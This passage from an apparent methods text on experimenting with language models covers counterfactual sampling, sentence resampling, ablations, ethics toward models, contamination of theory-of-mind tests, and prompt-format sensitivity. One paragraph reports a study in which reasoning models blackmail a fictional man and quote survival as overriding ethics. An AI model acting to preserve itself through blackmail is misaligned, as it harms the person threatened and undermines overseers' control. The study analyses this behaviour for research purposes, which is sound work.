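The Gumbel method, described in the previous section, adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total. Chatzi and colleagues chose it because it favours the original token unless the edit makes another token relatively more likely. That preference is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token first observed. Here "Refund" has a 40% chance in the replay and only 20% in a fresh draw.

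If the researcher knows exactly how the shop's software draws tokens, she can find out what it would have produced, but part of the answer will reflect an arbitrary detail of the program. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) measured how large that part can be, using two almost identical sets of probabilities for the same text. With the same random numbers, the line method chose different tokens for the two sets 3.7% of the time, and the Gumbel method did so 1.6% of the time. Most of the differences under the line method came from the arbitrary order in which the vocabulary was numbered.

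The average difference of 21 points is the same however the researcher pairs the runs, but shared random numbers can help her estimate it more precisely. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave different models the same random numbers on the same test questions and needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare their scores. In the refund example, suppose that 25 of 100 pairs lose the refund after the edit and 4 gain it. Sharing random numbers then reduces the standard error of the difference from 7 points to 5. Without them, she would need about twice as many replies to get the same precision. The benefit is probably smaller for long replies, because the two texts become less alike as they continue.

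Results that depend on how replies are paired are less reliable. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a judge choose the better of two models' replies and found that the models' win rates changed with the pairing. They also proved that the pairing can even change a ranking of several models.

A measured effect of zero can also mislead. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) analysed a toy agent whose search step returns 0 or 1 at random. A later step copies that result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two numbers. In a run where the later step reverses the result, changing the search from 1 to 0 with the random numbers held fixed changes the later step from 0 to 1, so the outcome stays at one half. The search therefore appears to have no effect in about one run in ten. Redrawing the later steps causes a different error if the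 researcher compares the new runs with the single original outcome, because a useless step before the search then gets the same score as the search. The researcher can avoid both errors by running the agent many times with each value of the step and comparing the average outcomes. The average is 0.95 after a search result of 1 and 0.05 after a result of 0, while the useless step makes no difference.

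### Branching at every sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used branching to find which sentences in a model's reasoning matter. They studied a version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion weights, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a single sentence can hardly change an answer that is always right. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, giving 20 solutions with an average of 144 sentences each.

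At each sentence $S_i$, they kept everything before it and drew two sets of 100 continuations. In one set the model continued after $S_i$. In the other it wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in that place and went on from there. Often $T_i$ merely repeated $S_i$ in other words, so they counted only the runs where a numerical measure of similarity showed a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is then

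$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p\,\|\,q\,] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the final answer without it. If the sentence makes no difference, the measure is zero. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and there is only one wrong answer, the measure is about 0.38.

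One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is written as 110, without the leading zero. In one correct solution, the model began working towards 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and the model later worked out why 20 was wrong.

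An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It missed sentence 13 because at that point the model had announced the conversion but not yet done it. Across the 20 solutions, the older method ranked calculations as most important. The resampling method gave higher scores to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, presumably because the calculations usually follow once the model has chosen a plan.

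Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. One weakness is that if either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing. The model may also write the removed idea again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this repetition by resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. In its fictional scenario, a model can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and removing them hardly changed what the models did, while sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

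The experiment is good evidence that the models' written sentences about survival did not drive their decision to blackmail Kyle, although a reader of the original transcripts could easily have concluded that they did it to save themselves. It is weaker evidence about the models' internal computations, which might favour survival even when the models don't write about it.

Macar and colleagues also found that the source of a replacement sentence matters. Sentences that they wrote themselves or took from other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. But when they had the model propose sentences at that point and picked those with the intended meaning, such as doubt, some of the chosen sentences eliminated the blackmail. Researchers who type their own words into a model's reasoning may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects its behaviour. A sentence the model proposes,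 though, may add something unintended, such as a new plan along with the doubt. The edit to the customer's message about the hospital avoids the risk of underestimation, because the model never writes the customer's words.

### Changing the weights and the internals

Developers can save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Testing a series of checkpoints resembles a longitudinal study, in which psychologists follow the same children for years. Such a study is slow, and some families drop out. If the psychologists think of a new question when the children are fifteen, they can't go back and ask it when the children were five, but researchers can test old checkpoints with new questions. An early checkpoint may not yet follow instructions, though, so a strange answer to a questionnaire may only mean that the model can't fill one in. The whole series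 also comes from one training run, so the results describe only how that model developed.

To learn what caused a behaviour, researchers can train two copies of a model from the same starting weights and include certain documents in the training of only one. Schulz and Scheuber controlled what each of their paired copies was exposed to. The closest human method is the twin study. Identical twins share their genes, but researchers can't decide what each twin will read for the next ten years.

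Suppose a researcher suspects that articles complaining about coffee prices make a model less willing to buy coffee at $8. She trains five pairs of copies, using a different random order of the training data for each pair. One copy in each pair gets the articles, and the other gets the same amount of unrelated text. The copies trained on the articles answer "yes" at $8 less often, by 8, 5, 12, 6 and 9 percentage points, which gives an average of 8 points and a standard error of about 1.2. She has five observations, one for each pair, however many answers she collects from each copy. Few researchers can afford to train even one large model from scratch, so most would give a finished model some further training, and documents may have a different effect at that stage. Leaving documents out can also have no measurable effect if other documents in the training data contain the same complaint.

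Researchers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations, the values that the model computes while it runs. They can switch off one component, compare the model's behaviour with and without it, and switch it on again. Neurologists, by comparison, have to study brain lesions caused by strokes and accidents, and seldom know how the patient behaved before. Bogdan and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier part of the text influences the next token. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that contain plans. Switching these heads off reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads.

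The comparison with random heads helps rule out general damage. *VERS* (2026) describes a careful version of this control. A tool translated a model's activations into a written explanation, which the researchers edited. They converted the edit back into numbers, added these to the activations at one point in the reasoning, and checked whether the model's next paragraph began with doubt. For comparison, they added random numbers of the same overall size. At larger strengths the random numbers also suppressed doubt, so the researchers kept the edits weak.

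Even a precise change can have wide effects. Ravfogel and colleagues altered the models GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b with common techniques for changing one fact or concept, then reconstructed how particular sentences would have read after the change. Changes aimed at gender also altered text unrelated to gender. Lesions in people raise the same difficulty, since a stroke seldom damages only the region that a neurologist wants to study.

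### Access and generality

How much of this a researcher can do depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, she can usually branch a conversation, because the programming interface accepts whatever transcript she sends. She often can't branch the model's reasoning, since many companies show only a summary of it. Normally only the company's staff can access checkpoints, training data and activations. Outsiders can use open models, but the results may not apply to the closed model the shop has installed.

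The 21-point difference comes from one conversation, and better access would not make it apply to others. Suppose that the effect of mentioning a hospital varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the researcher estimates the typical effect from 100 replies per version in one conversation, the standard error is about 21 points ($\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.21$), and she can't calculate it without data from other conversations. If she instead draws one reply per version from each of 100 conversations, the standard error is about 7 points. Holland warned that an average over many people may be irrelevant to the one person of interest. Researchers studying a language model can easily make the opposite mistake of learning about one case in great detail without knowing whether it is typical.

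### What researchers owe their subjects

Most of these experiments would be unethical to run on people, even if they were possible. Participants normally have to know what a study involves, agree to it freely and be able to leave at any time. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) weighs the risks before the study starts. It may allow some deception if the researchers have a good reason and tell participants the truth afterwards. It would not let researchers damage a healthy brain to see what stops working, keep one twin from learning something for ten years, or put someone through the same distressing conversation a hundred times.

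A study on a language model usually needs no such approval unless it also involves people, as it often does. If the shop's researcher branches from a real conversation, the experiment involves the customer, who told the shop about her illness to get a refund and hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

It is unsettled whether researchers owe the model itself anything. The usual argument that they don't is that a model has no experiences, so nothing that happens in a run can be bad for it. On this view, a model that writes about its distress is only continuing a text, and its answers to the anxiety questionnaires described earlier can't establish that it feels anything. There is a case for some caution even without believing that models suffer, because nobody has a reliable test for experience in a machine. A researcher can repeat a run thousands of times in an afternoon, so if models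 do have experiences, the harm could be very large. A modest precaution is to create distressing conversations only when the research question needs them, and only as many as the statistics require. This would hinder research very little, while stricter rules could block useful work, including tests that protect people from harmful models.

Copying the rules for human participants would not be enough, because consent is hard to apply to a model. A researcher could ask a model whether it agrees to an experiment, but its answer would depend on its training and on how she worded the request. If it agreed in 62 of 100 runs, it would be hard to say whether it had consented. She could also save the conversation and generate new replies until the model agreed.

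## Published experiments in the training data

Psychologists prefer participants who don't know the experiment. In the coffee study on people, the researcher can ask shoppers whether they have seen the question before, and few of 200 strangers will have read the published paper. She can't assume that a language model is equally unfamiliar with the study, because its training text may contain the paper, the questions, the results and other people's comments on them. Researchers call this training-data overlap, or contamination.

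### How a classic study reaches a model

The Sally–Anne test, which dates from 1985, is one of the best-known experiments in developmental psychology. A child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved. Psychologists use the test to find out whether a child has a theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people have their own beliefs, which may be false.

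The story appears in the original paper and many textbooks, and has spread from there to lecture notes, revision cards and forum threads where students compare exam answers. Researchers also share test items as files with the answers attached. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) adds that the questions and answers developers use later in training may resemble a test, and that someone who wants a high score may add the test itself. Researchers also keep writing about famous studies. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and found that most used false-belief tests, usually Sally–Anne or a similar task with a mislabelled container.

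A model may learn four things from its training data. It may memorise the exact item, so that it reliably completes the Sally story with "basket". It may learn the usual answer to such items, which is the place where the owner left the object, whatever the names and objects are. It may learn the reported finding, for instance that children start to pass the test between about four and six. Finally, it can learn the general pattern of human behaviour without the published experiments, because novels, news reports and letters are full of people looking for things where they last put them.

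| What the model has learned | Claim this undermines | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The model can solve a story it has not met | This version answers "basket" to this story |
| The usual answer | The model keeps track of what each character knows | It will answer most ordinary stories of this kind correctly |
| The reported finding | The model can forecast experiments nobody has run | It can tell a student what the experiment found |
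| The general pattern | The model reaches its answers in the way people do | It can forecast what people do in familiar situations |

A retailer that wants to know how often its assistant would buy the $8 coffee can therefore ignore overlap with the training data, because the assistant will behave the same way wherever its answers come from. Overlap does matter if the retailer uses the model to forecast what shoppers will do. The model should have learned from training that people buy less when prices rise. But if the training text also included the report that purchases of this coffee fell by 21 points, a perfect forecast for this coffee doesn't show how well the model would do for a new brand of tea.

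Overlap makes a test score hard to interpret even when it affects only some of the items. Suppose that a model has memorised a share $c$ of the items and gets all of those right, and that it solves a share $s$ of the others. Its score is

$$c + (1-c)s.$$

A score of 80% doesn't by itself show how much of a test a model has memorised. The model may have memorised none of it and solve 80% of new items, or it may have memorised half and solve only 60% of new items.

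### People who have seen the task before

Human participants may also have seen an experiment before. Survey platforms let the same person take part in many studies, and researchers often reuse popular tasks. Someone who has already seen a trick question remembers the trick, and someone who saw the coffee priced at $5 last week can compare that with this week's $8.

Experienced participants can shrink an effect. Suppose that 30 of every 100 shoppers have taken a similar study, that they now guess what it is about, and that the price changes their answers by only half as much as it changes other people's. The measured fall in purchases is then

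$$0.7 \times 21 + 0.3 \times 10.5 \approx 18 \text{ points},$$

and the researcher needs nearly 40% more people to detect it with the same reliability. Familiarity could also enlarge an effect, if the participants guess the hypothesis and try to be helpful.

Researchers studying people can exclude those who took part in earlier studies, or ask about previous experience and compare experienced participants with inexperienced ones. Neither method works with a language model, because every run uses the same weights. Either all the runs have been exposed to the earlier study or none have, so there is no inexperienced group to compare with. A model's training text also often includes the study's conclusion, which participants on a survey platform rarely learn.

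### The dispute over false beliefs

The longest argument about overlap began in February 2023 with the first version of Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Kosinski (2023) gave several models new versions of the classic false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She can't see inside but reads the label. GPT-3.5, the best model in that version of the study, gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". It also correctly identified the contents as popcorn. Kosinski judged its performance comparable to that of nine-year-old children, and argued that readers had to either accept that the model had a theory of mind or doubt the tests that psychologists use on children.

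Within weeks, Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changing the stories in ways that should change the answer. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. It gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the misleading label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman changed the story so that the cat was on the basket and then on the box, where John would see it when he looked around the room. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John thinks the cat is on the basket.

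When Ullman asked what Sam, who is delighted with her transparent bag, loves eating, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn. In an earlier version of the prompt, an accidental double space had made it favour chocolate.

Ullman uses an analogy to argue that a few failures can outweigh dozens of successes. If a machine gets 100 multiplication problems such as 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should say it has learned to multiply with 99% accuracy. The failure is better evidence than the successes, because a machine that had memorised its tables would produce this pattern.

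Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's examples into a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from his owner. The researchers wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 stories and ran them on a series of OpenAI models at temperature zero. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the questions about beliefs correctly on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 0% both on the versions with transparent containers and on those where the object was on the container instead of in it.

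GPT-4 must have applied some rule consistently to get every question wrong, since guessing between two possible answers would have been right about half the time. The usual rule for false-belief stories produces these wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example from ChatGPT, in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT replied that Natalie would look in box A because she hadn't seen the ring move, which would be right if she had left the room before Michal moved it.

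For objects on containers, GPT-4 scored zero and an older model, text-davinci-002, scored 71.4%. This doesn't show that the older model understood beliefs better, because a model that ignored beliefs and named the object's real location would get every one of these altered stories right. The samples were also small. There were only 73 stories across all five categories of moved-object task, and 10 right answers out of 14 would give 71.4%.

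The obvious explanation for these failures is that the models memorised the usual answer, but there are others. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time, designing each change to test one hypothesis about the error. They concluded that models often failed because they missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may assume that every detail matters, including a label that Sam can't read. A further test could distinguish these explanations by using a story about a plain glass jar of coins, with no label and no departing owner. A model that also goes wrong on this story lacks the inference, but if it goes wrong only when the story resembles the classic one, overlap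 with the training data is the better explanation.

Kosinski addressed part of the criticism in the final version, published as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of its 40 tasks has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model has to get all eight right to solve the task, so it can't succeed by always giving the usual answer. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-3.5, which had solved 93% of the stories in the first version, solved 20%. Stricter scoring explains only part of the drop, because a model that got each scenario right 93% of the time, with independent errors, would still solve 56% of the tasks ($0.93^8 \approx 0.56$). The rest probably reflects the control stories, where the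 usual answer is wrong.

The largest comparison with people, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, was published the same year. Strachan and colleagues gave a battery of tests to GPT and LLaMA2 models and to 1,907 human participants. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to spot a faux pas, a remark that the speaker didn't realise would embarrass or hurt someone. The faux pas test was the only one on which LLaMA2 beat people. Follow-up experiments suggested that both faux pas scores were misleading. LLaMA2 may have scored well because it tended to say that speakers were ignorant, which is the right answer for a faux pas. The GPT models seemed able to make the inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion.

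*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns that collections of theory-of-mind tasks from earlier work were probably in GPT-4's training data, so its high scores on such tasks may partly reflect memorised wording. This objection is weaker for Kosinski's tasks, which were newly written, but new stories can still share the pattern of old ones. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, compare the problem with research on animals, where scientists built a case by ruling out simpler explanations one by one. Kosinski's controls exclude some simple rules, and Pang and colleagues want researchers to test other explanations, such as learned associations, in the same way. Lin calls it a category error to claim that a model has a theory of mind on evidence that would only justify using it as a tool.

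The models in this part of the dispute are all old now, but Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested newer ones between August and October 2025, using games instead of stories. In the inspection game, the participant is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, and a computer program plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. The program adapts to the employee's expectations, so no published answer key can list the right moves. GPT-5's average payoff was 26.6, which did not differ significantly from that of 67 people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 when it received only the rules and the history of play, and 27.8 when the prompt also made it predict the employer's next move. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted better than people did to increasingly sophisticated opponents. The researchers had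 renamed the three moves J, Q and Z because models show biases in the familiar version.

These results make it hard to argue that recent models can only repeat familiar answers about other minds. They are weaker evidence that the models represent an opponent's beliefs, since a good payoff can have other causes. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned 22.4 instead of 14.2 when it had to make predictions, even though its predictions were right less often than a coin toss. The games also don't show how GPT-5 would answer a story about a transparent bag. A correct answer would mean less today than in 2023, because Ullman's stories have been public since then.

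### Repeating published experiments on models

Unlike false-belief stories, most psychology experiments have no right answers, so researchers usually test whether a model shows the effect that the published study found in people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports the results of a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated dozens of psychological experiments on GPT-4. The model reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, such as a lower willingness to buy at a higher price. It reproduced 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when price matters more to poorer shoppers.

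A model can score high partly by reproducing published effects that people don't show, so these figures support using models in place of people less than they seem to. Suppose that, since many published findings fail to replicate, only 60 of 100 main effects would hold up with new participants. A model that reproduces 77 of them must then have matched the literature rather than human behaviour on at least 17. The best way to tell which of the two a model is matching is to check whether it shows effects that later failed to replicate with people.

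In the project by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4's effects were often larger than the human ones, and it produced significant results where the original studies had found none. A model that had mainly learned that psychology experiments find effects would make these errors. The effects may also be inflated because runs of one model often vary less than people do.

Hoq and Weninger's own test shows that the direction of an effect is easier for models to get right than its size. They used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some with and some without a credibility label supplied by an AI system. Three models then answered as each of these people, based on a short description that included the person's politics. People rated headlines from their own political side about 0.50 points higher than headlines from the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2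 and 0.18 for the much smaller Gemma 2, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2, showed none. The labels affected the ratings of all three models, as they did people's, so a researcher who checked only for an effect would have passed all three. But after setting aside the other factors, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and nearly 17% in Llama's.

The strongest way to answer the charge of memorisation is to have the model predict experiments whose results were unpublished when its training ended. The training text cannot contain those findings, so a correct forecast must come from something more general. For the test to be convincing, the researcher needs to choose a set of finished but unpublished studies before anyone sees how the model does on them. She also needs to compare the sizes of the predicted and true effects. If the true effects are 2, 4 and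 6 points and the model forecasts 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is three times too large.

Even if a model passes such a test, its training text may describe ten similar studies with similar results, because researchers often run new experiments on old theories. This overlap isn't a problem for someone who wants forecasts, since human experts draw on the same literature. It matters when a researcher wants to use the model in a field with no earlier studies, or on a question where the published findings are wrong.

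### Centaur and the reworded moral judgments

Binz and colleagues went further and deliberately trained a model on experimental data. They built Centaur by training the open model Llama 3.1 70B further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, and said it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Bowers and colleagues objected that nobody had given Centaur difficult tests, that it lacks the limits of human cognition and so may behave in ways no person could, and that it is unclear how to extract a psychological theory from it. Centaur also failed to reproduce the human pattern in the money request game described earlier.

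The difficulty of a test for a model trained in this way depends on how much the test differs from the training data. Predicting behaviour in an experiment with a new task is much harder than predicting what one more participant will do in one of the 160 experiments, which requires only that people resemble each other.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, wanted test items that were worded much like published material but differed greatly in meaning. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios, all from published research, correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". They had 374 people rate either the original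 or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

Every model's ratings of the original scenarios agreed almost perfectly with people's. Rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings but often had little effect on the models'. The average human rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (+2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), while GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns +3.86 and +3.81.

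| | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Centaur did hardly better than the Llama model it was made from, so its further training seems to have added little here. However, neither model's correlation differed significantly from the human one after Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. In a separate analysis that fitted lines to the human and model ratings, both models did differ significantly from humans.

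This is good evidence that agreement on published scenarios can collapse when the meaning changes, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence for the title's broad claim, because the study used 30 sentences and three of the four models date from 2024 or earlier. People, too, may have read what they expected to read. They gave an average rating of +1.76 to a person who "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection", perhaps because many of them misread "into" as "across".

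The experiment also can't establish that overlap caused the models' errors. A model might take "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although the instructions warned that odd words were not mistakes. To test this, a researcher could write 30 new scenarios and alter them in the same way. If the models miss as many of those changes, the cause is how they read rather than what they have memorised.

### Detecting overlap

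Researchers can test for overlap in several ways, each of which detects a different kind. Altering the items, as Ullman and Schröder did, mainly shows whether a model relies on the usual answer. This method can wrongly suggest overlap if the altered items are simply harder. It can also miss overlap if the model has learned the altered versions too, or if they keep the feature that reveals the answer.

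Who or what writes the alterations also matters. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rephrase about 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, without changing what a correct answer required. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. The rise may be due to chance, given so few questions, or GPT-4o's own phrasing may be easier for it. Either possibility makes the falls in the other models harder to interpret.

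Researchers can check more directly whether the exact item was in the training data by removing part of the test and asking the model to fill it in. In another experiment, Reddy and Karmakar told the models which option was correct and had them write out a missing wrong option. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. When a word was missing from the question itself, they supplied it 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar treat this as strong evidence of memorisation, because a word picked at random from the whole vocabulary would almost never be right.

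That comparison greatly overstates the evidence for memorisation. If the other options are 2, 4 and 16, it's easy to guess that the missing one is 8, and a missing word can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence. The published questions should be compared with newly written ones of the same kind, and only a higher success rate on the published questions would indicate memorisation. Faulty runs can also distort the results. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option or word exactly, which the researchers interpret as a distinctive form of memory. But it also answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something probably went wrong with the test. Even a well-run check of this kind can't detect whether a model has learned a study's findings if it can't recite the text.

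Material newer than the training cut-off, the date at which the training text ends, avoids these difficulties in principle. Aher and colleagues added new questions to their general-knowledge quiz, which served a similar purpose. Text-davinci-003 was implausibly exact on those too, so memory of the published experiment could not explain the result. Using newer material fails if the developer adds more recent text in later training, or if the model can search the web. A new item may also be an old one with different names. Old and new items also need to be equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee.

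Shapira and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to compare models on public and unpublished questions, because one test of social reasoning has a second set that its creators kept secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each did about as well on a random sample of the secret questions as on a random sample of the public ones. The researchers rightly call this inconclusive, because although it is evidence against a large advantage from memorised items, the models may have trained on similar questions that helped with both sets.

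For the few models whose developers publish the training text, a researcher can search it for the study. This is the only way to check for the study directly instead of inferring its presence from the model's behaviour. An exact search misses paraphrases and translations, and may miss a textbook summary that reports the finding without quoting any items. For other models, people sometimes search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar did this for 513 questions and flagged the 13.8% whose search results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. A web search can show that a question was available online, but not that a developer used the page for training.

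Finding a test in the training text doesn't prove that the model learned it, so researchers need to investigate further. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. Shapira and colleagues used a BIG-bench test on reasoning about what people know and believe. GPT-4 scored 43%, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. However, this test may not have been among the data OpenAI used.

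Many researchers will not have the training text and cannot wait for new experiments, but they can still combine the other methods, checking first for the kind of overlap that would undermine their claim. Someone who says a model understands false beliefs should alter the stories so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Someone who says it can forecast human behaviour should test it on unpublished results. No test can remove the general pattern of human behaviour from the training text. Shapira and colleagues therefore argue that without access to the training data, nobody can test a claim that theory of mind emerged by itself.

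### When research on AI becomes training text

Studies of language models also end up on the web, where developers collect text to train the next models. Ullman declined to supply a program that would generate altered stories in bulk, because a later model could train on its output and pass the test without revealing what it had learned. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for publishing even the stories in his paper.

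A later model that gets the transparent bag right may therefore have learned to work out what Sam can see, or it may have learned that the answer in stories with transparent bags is "popcorn". To tell which, a researcher needs another variation, such as a transparent bag in a dark room, which will be of little use for testing the next generation of models once she publishes it. The published items may also help a later model recognise that it is being tested. Ullman thinks that even passing many more variations would not settle the question. A psychologist can trust the tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because judgments about minds should take into account how the answers are produced.

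Training data can include reports of findings as well as test items. If many articles say that AI systems rate gains more strongly than losses, a model trained on them can use that claim to predict what an AI assistant would say about winning £5. The next study might then confirm the finding partly because the earlier ones were published. Psychology has a milder version of this problem. People also read about psychology, but few participants have read a large share of the literature on people like themselves. Researchers who can train their own models could measure the effect with the paired copies described in the previous section.

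A researcher who has written 400 items can protect her study by publishing 200, chosen at random, and keeping the rest private. Suppose a model released two years later scores 95% on the published half and 70% on the private half. The 25-point difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it, and 70% is the better estimate of what the model can do with new items. Each time she tests a closed model on the private half, she sends those items to the company that trains its successor, so she should check whether the company keeps them and may use them for training.

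## Small changes of wording and tests made for people

Ullman changed the false-belief stories in ways that also changed the right answer. A researcher can also reword a question without changing its meaning. In the coffee study, she could write "purchase" for "buy", list "no" before "yes", or label the two answers (A) and (B). We wouldn't expect adding brackets to change the 200 shoppers' answers, but it sometimes changes a language model's. This makes it hard to tell whether a test measures the model or the effect of the wording, especially if psychologists developed the test for people.

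### How the format shifts an answer

Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording are different sequences of tokens, and the model calculates the score of every possible answer from those tokens. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict text, including patterns unrelated to meaning. If the training text contains more answer keys with (B) than with (C), the label (B) may raise the score of the option next to it. An option's position in the list can also raise its score.

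Suppose that the content of a question favours "yes" over "no" by $c$ units of score, and that the format adds another $b$ units. At temperature 1, the formula for turning scores into probabilities gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = c + b.$$

If the content favours neither answer ($c = 0$), a change of format that moves $b$ from −1 to +1 raises the chance of a "yes" from 27% to 73%. If the content strongly favours "yes" ($c = 3$), the same change raises it only from 88% to 98%. Format can therefore affect close questions much more than easy ones. At temperature zero the difference is even larger, because the answer changes only when $c + b$ changes sign, which happens in the first case but not in the second. Real formats are less regular than this, since the same label may push different questions in different directions.

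### Separators, capitals and spaces

The most trivial changes to a prompt affect only its formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote rules for generating equivalent formats. The rules vary the separator after a word such as "Passage", the capitalisation, the spacing and the numbering style, but keep the words the same. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and searched for the ones with the highest and lowest accuracy. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, differed by 76 percentage points between two formats.

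The 76-point gap that Lin and others quote was the most extreme case, and the median gap was 7.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten formats are typically about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. On an ordinary task, a format picked at random would usually score within a few points of the average.

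A shift of a few points in score can reverse a comparison between two models. Sclar and colleagues looked at cases where LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points. With a different prompt format, the lower-scoring model came out ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time, and in about three quarters of these reversals both results were statistically significant. Two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions because one used a colon in the prompt and the other used a dash. Using the same format for both models doesn't make the comparison fair, because a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another.

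### The car with failed brakes

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The researcher Kazuhiro Takemoto put many such scenarios to language models, which had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". He reported that most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated his study with LLaMa2-7B-chat on 50,000 scenarios and got virtually the same results for that model. When they then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed.

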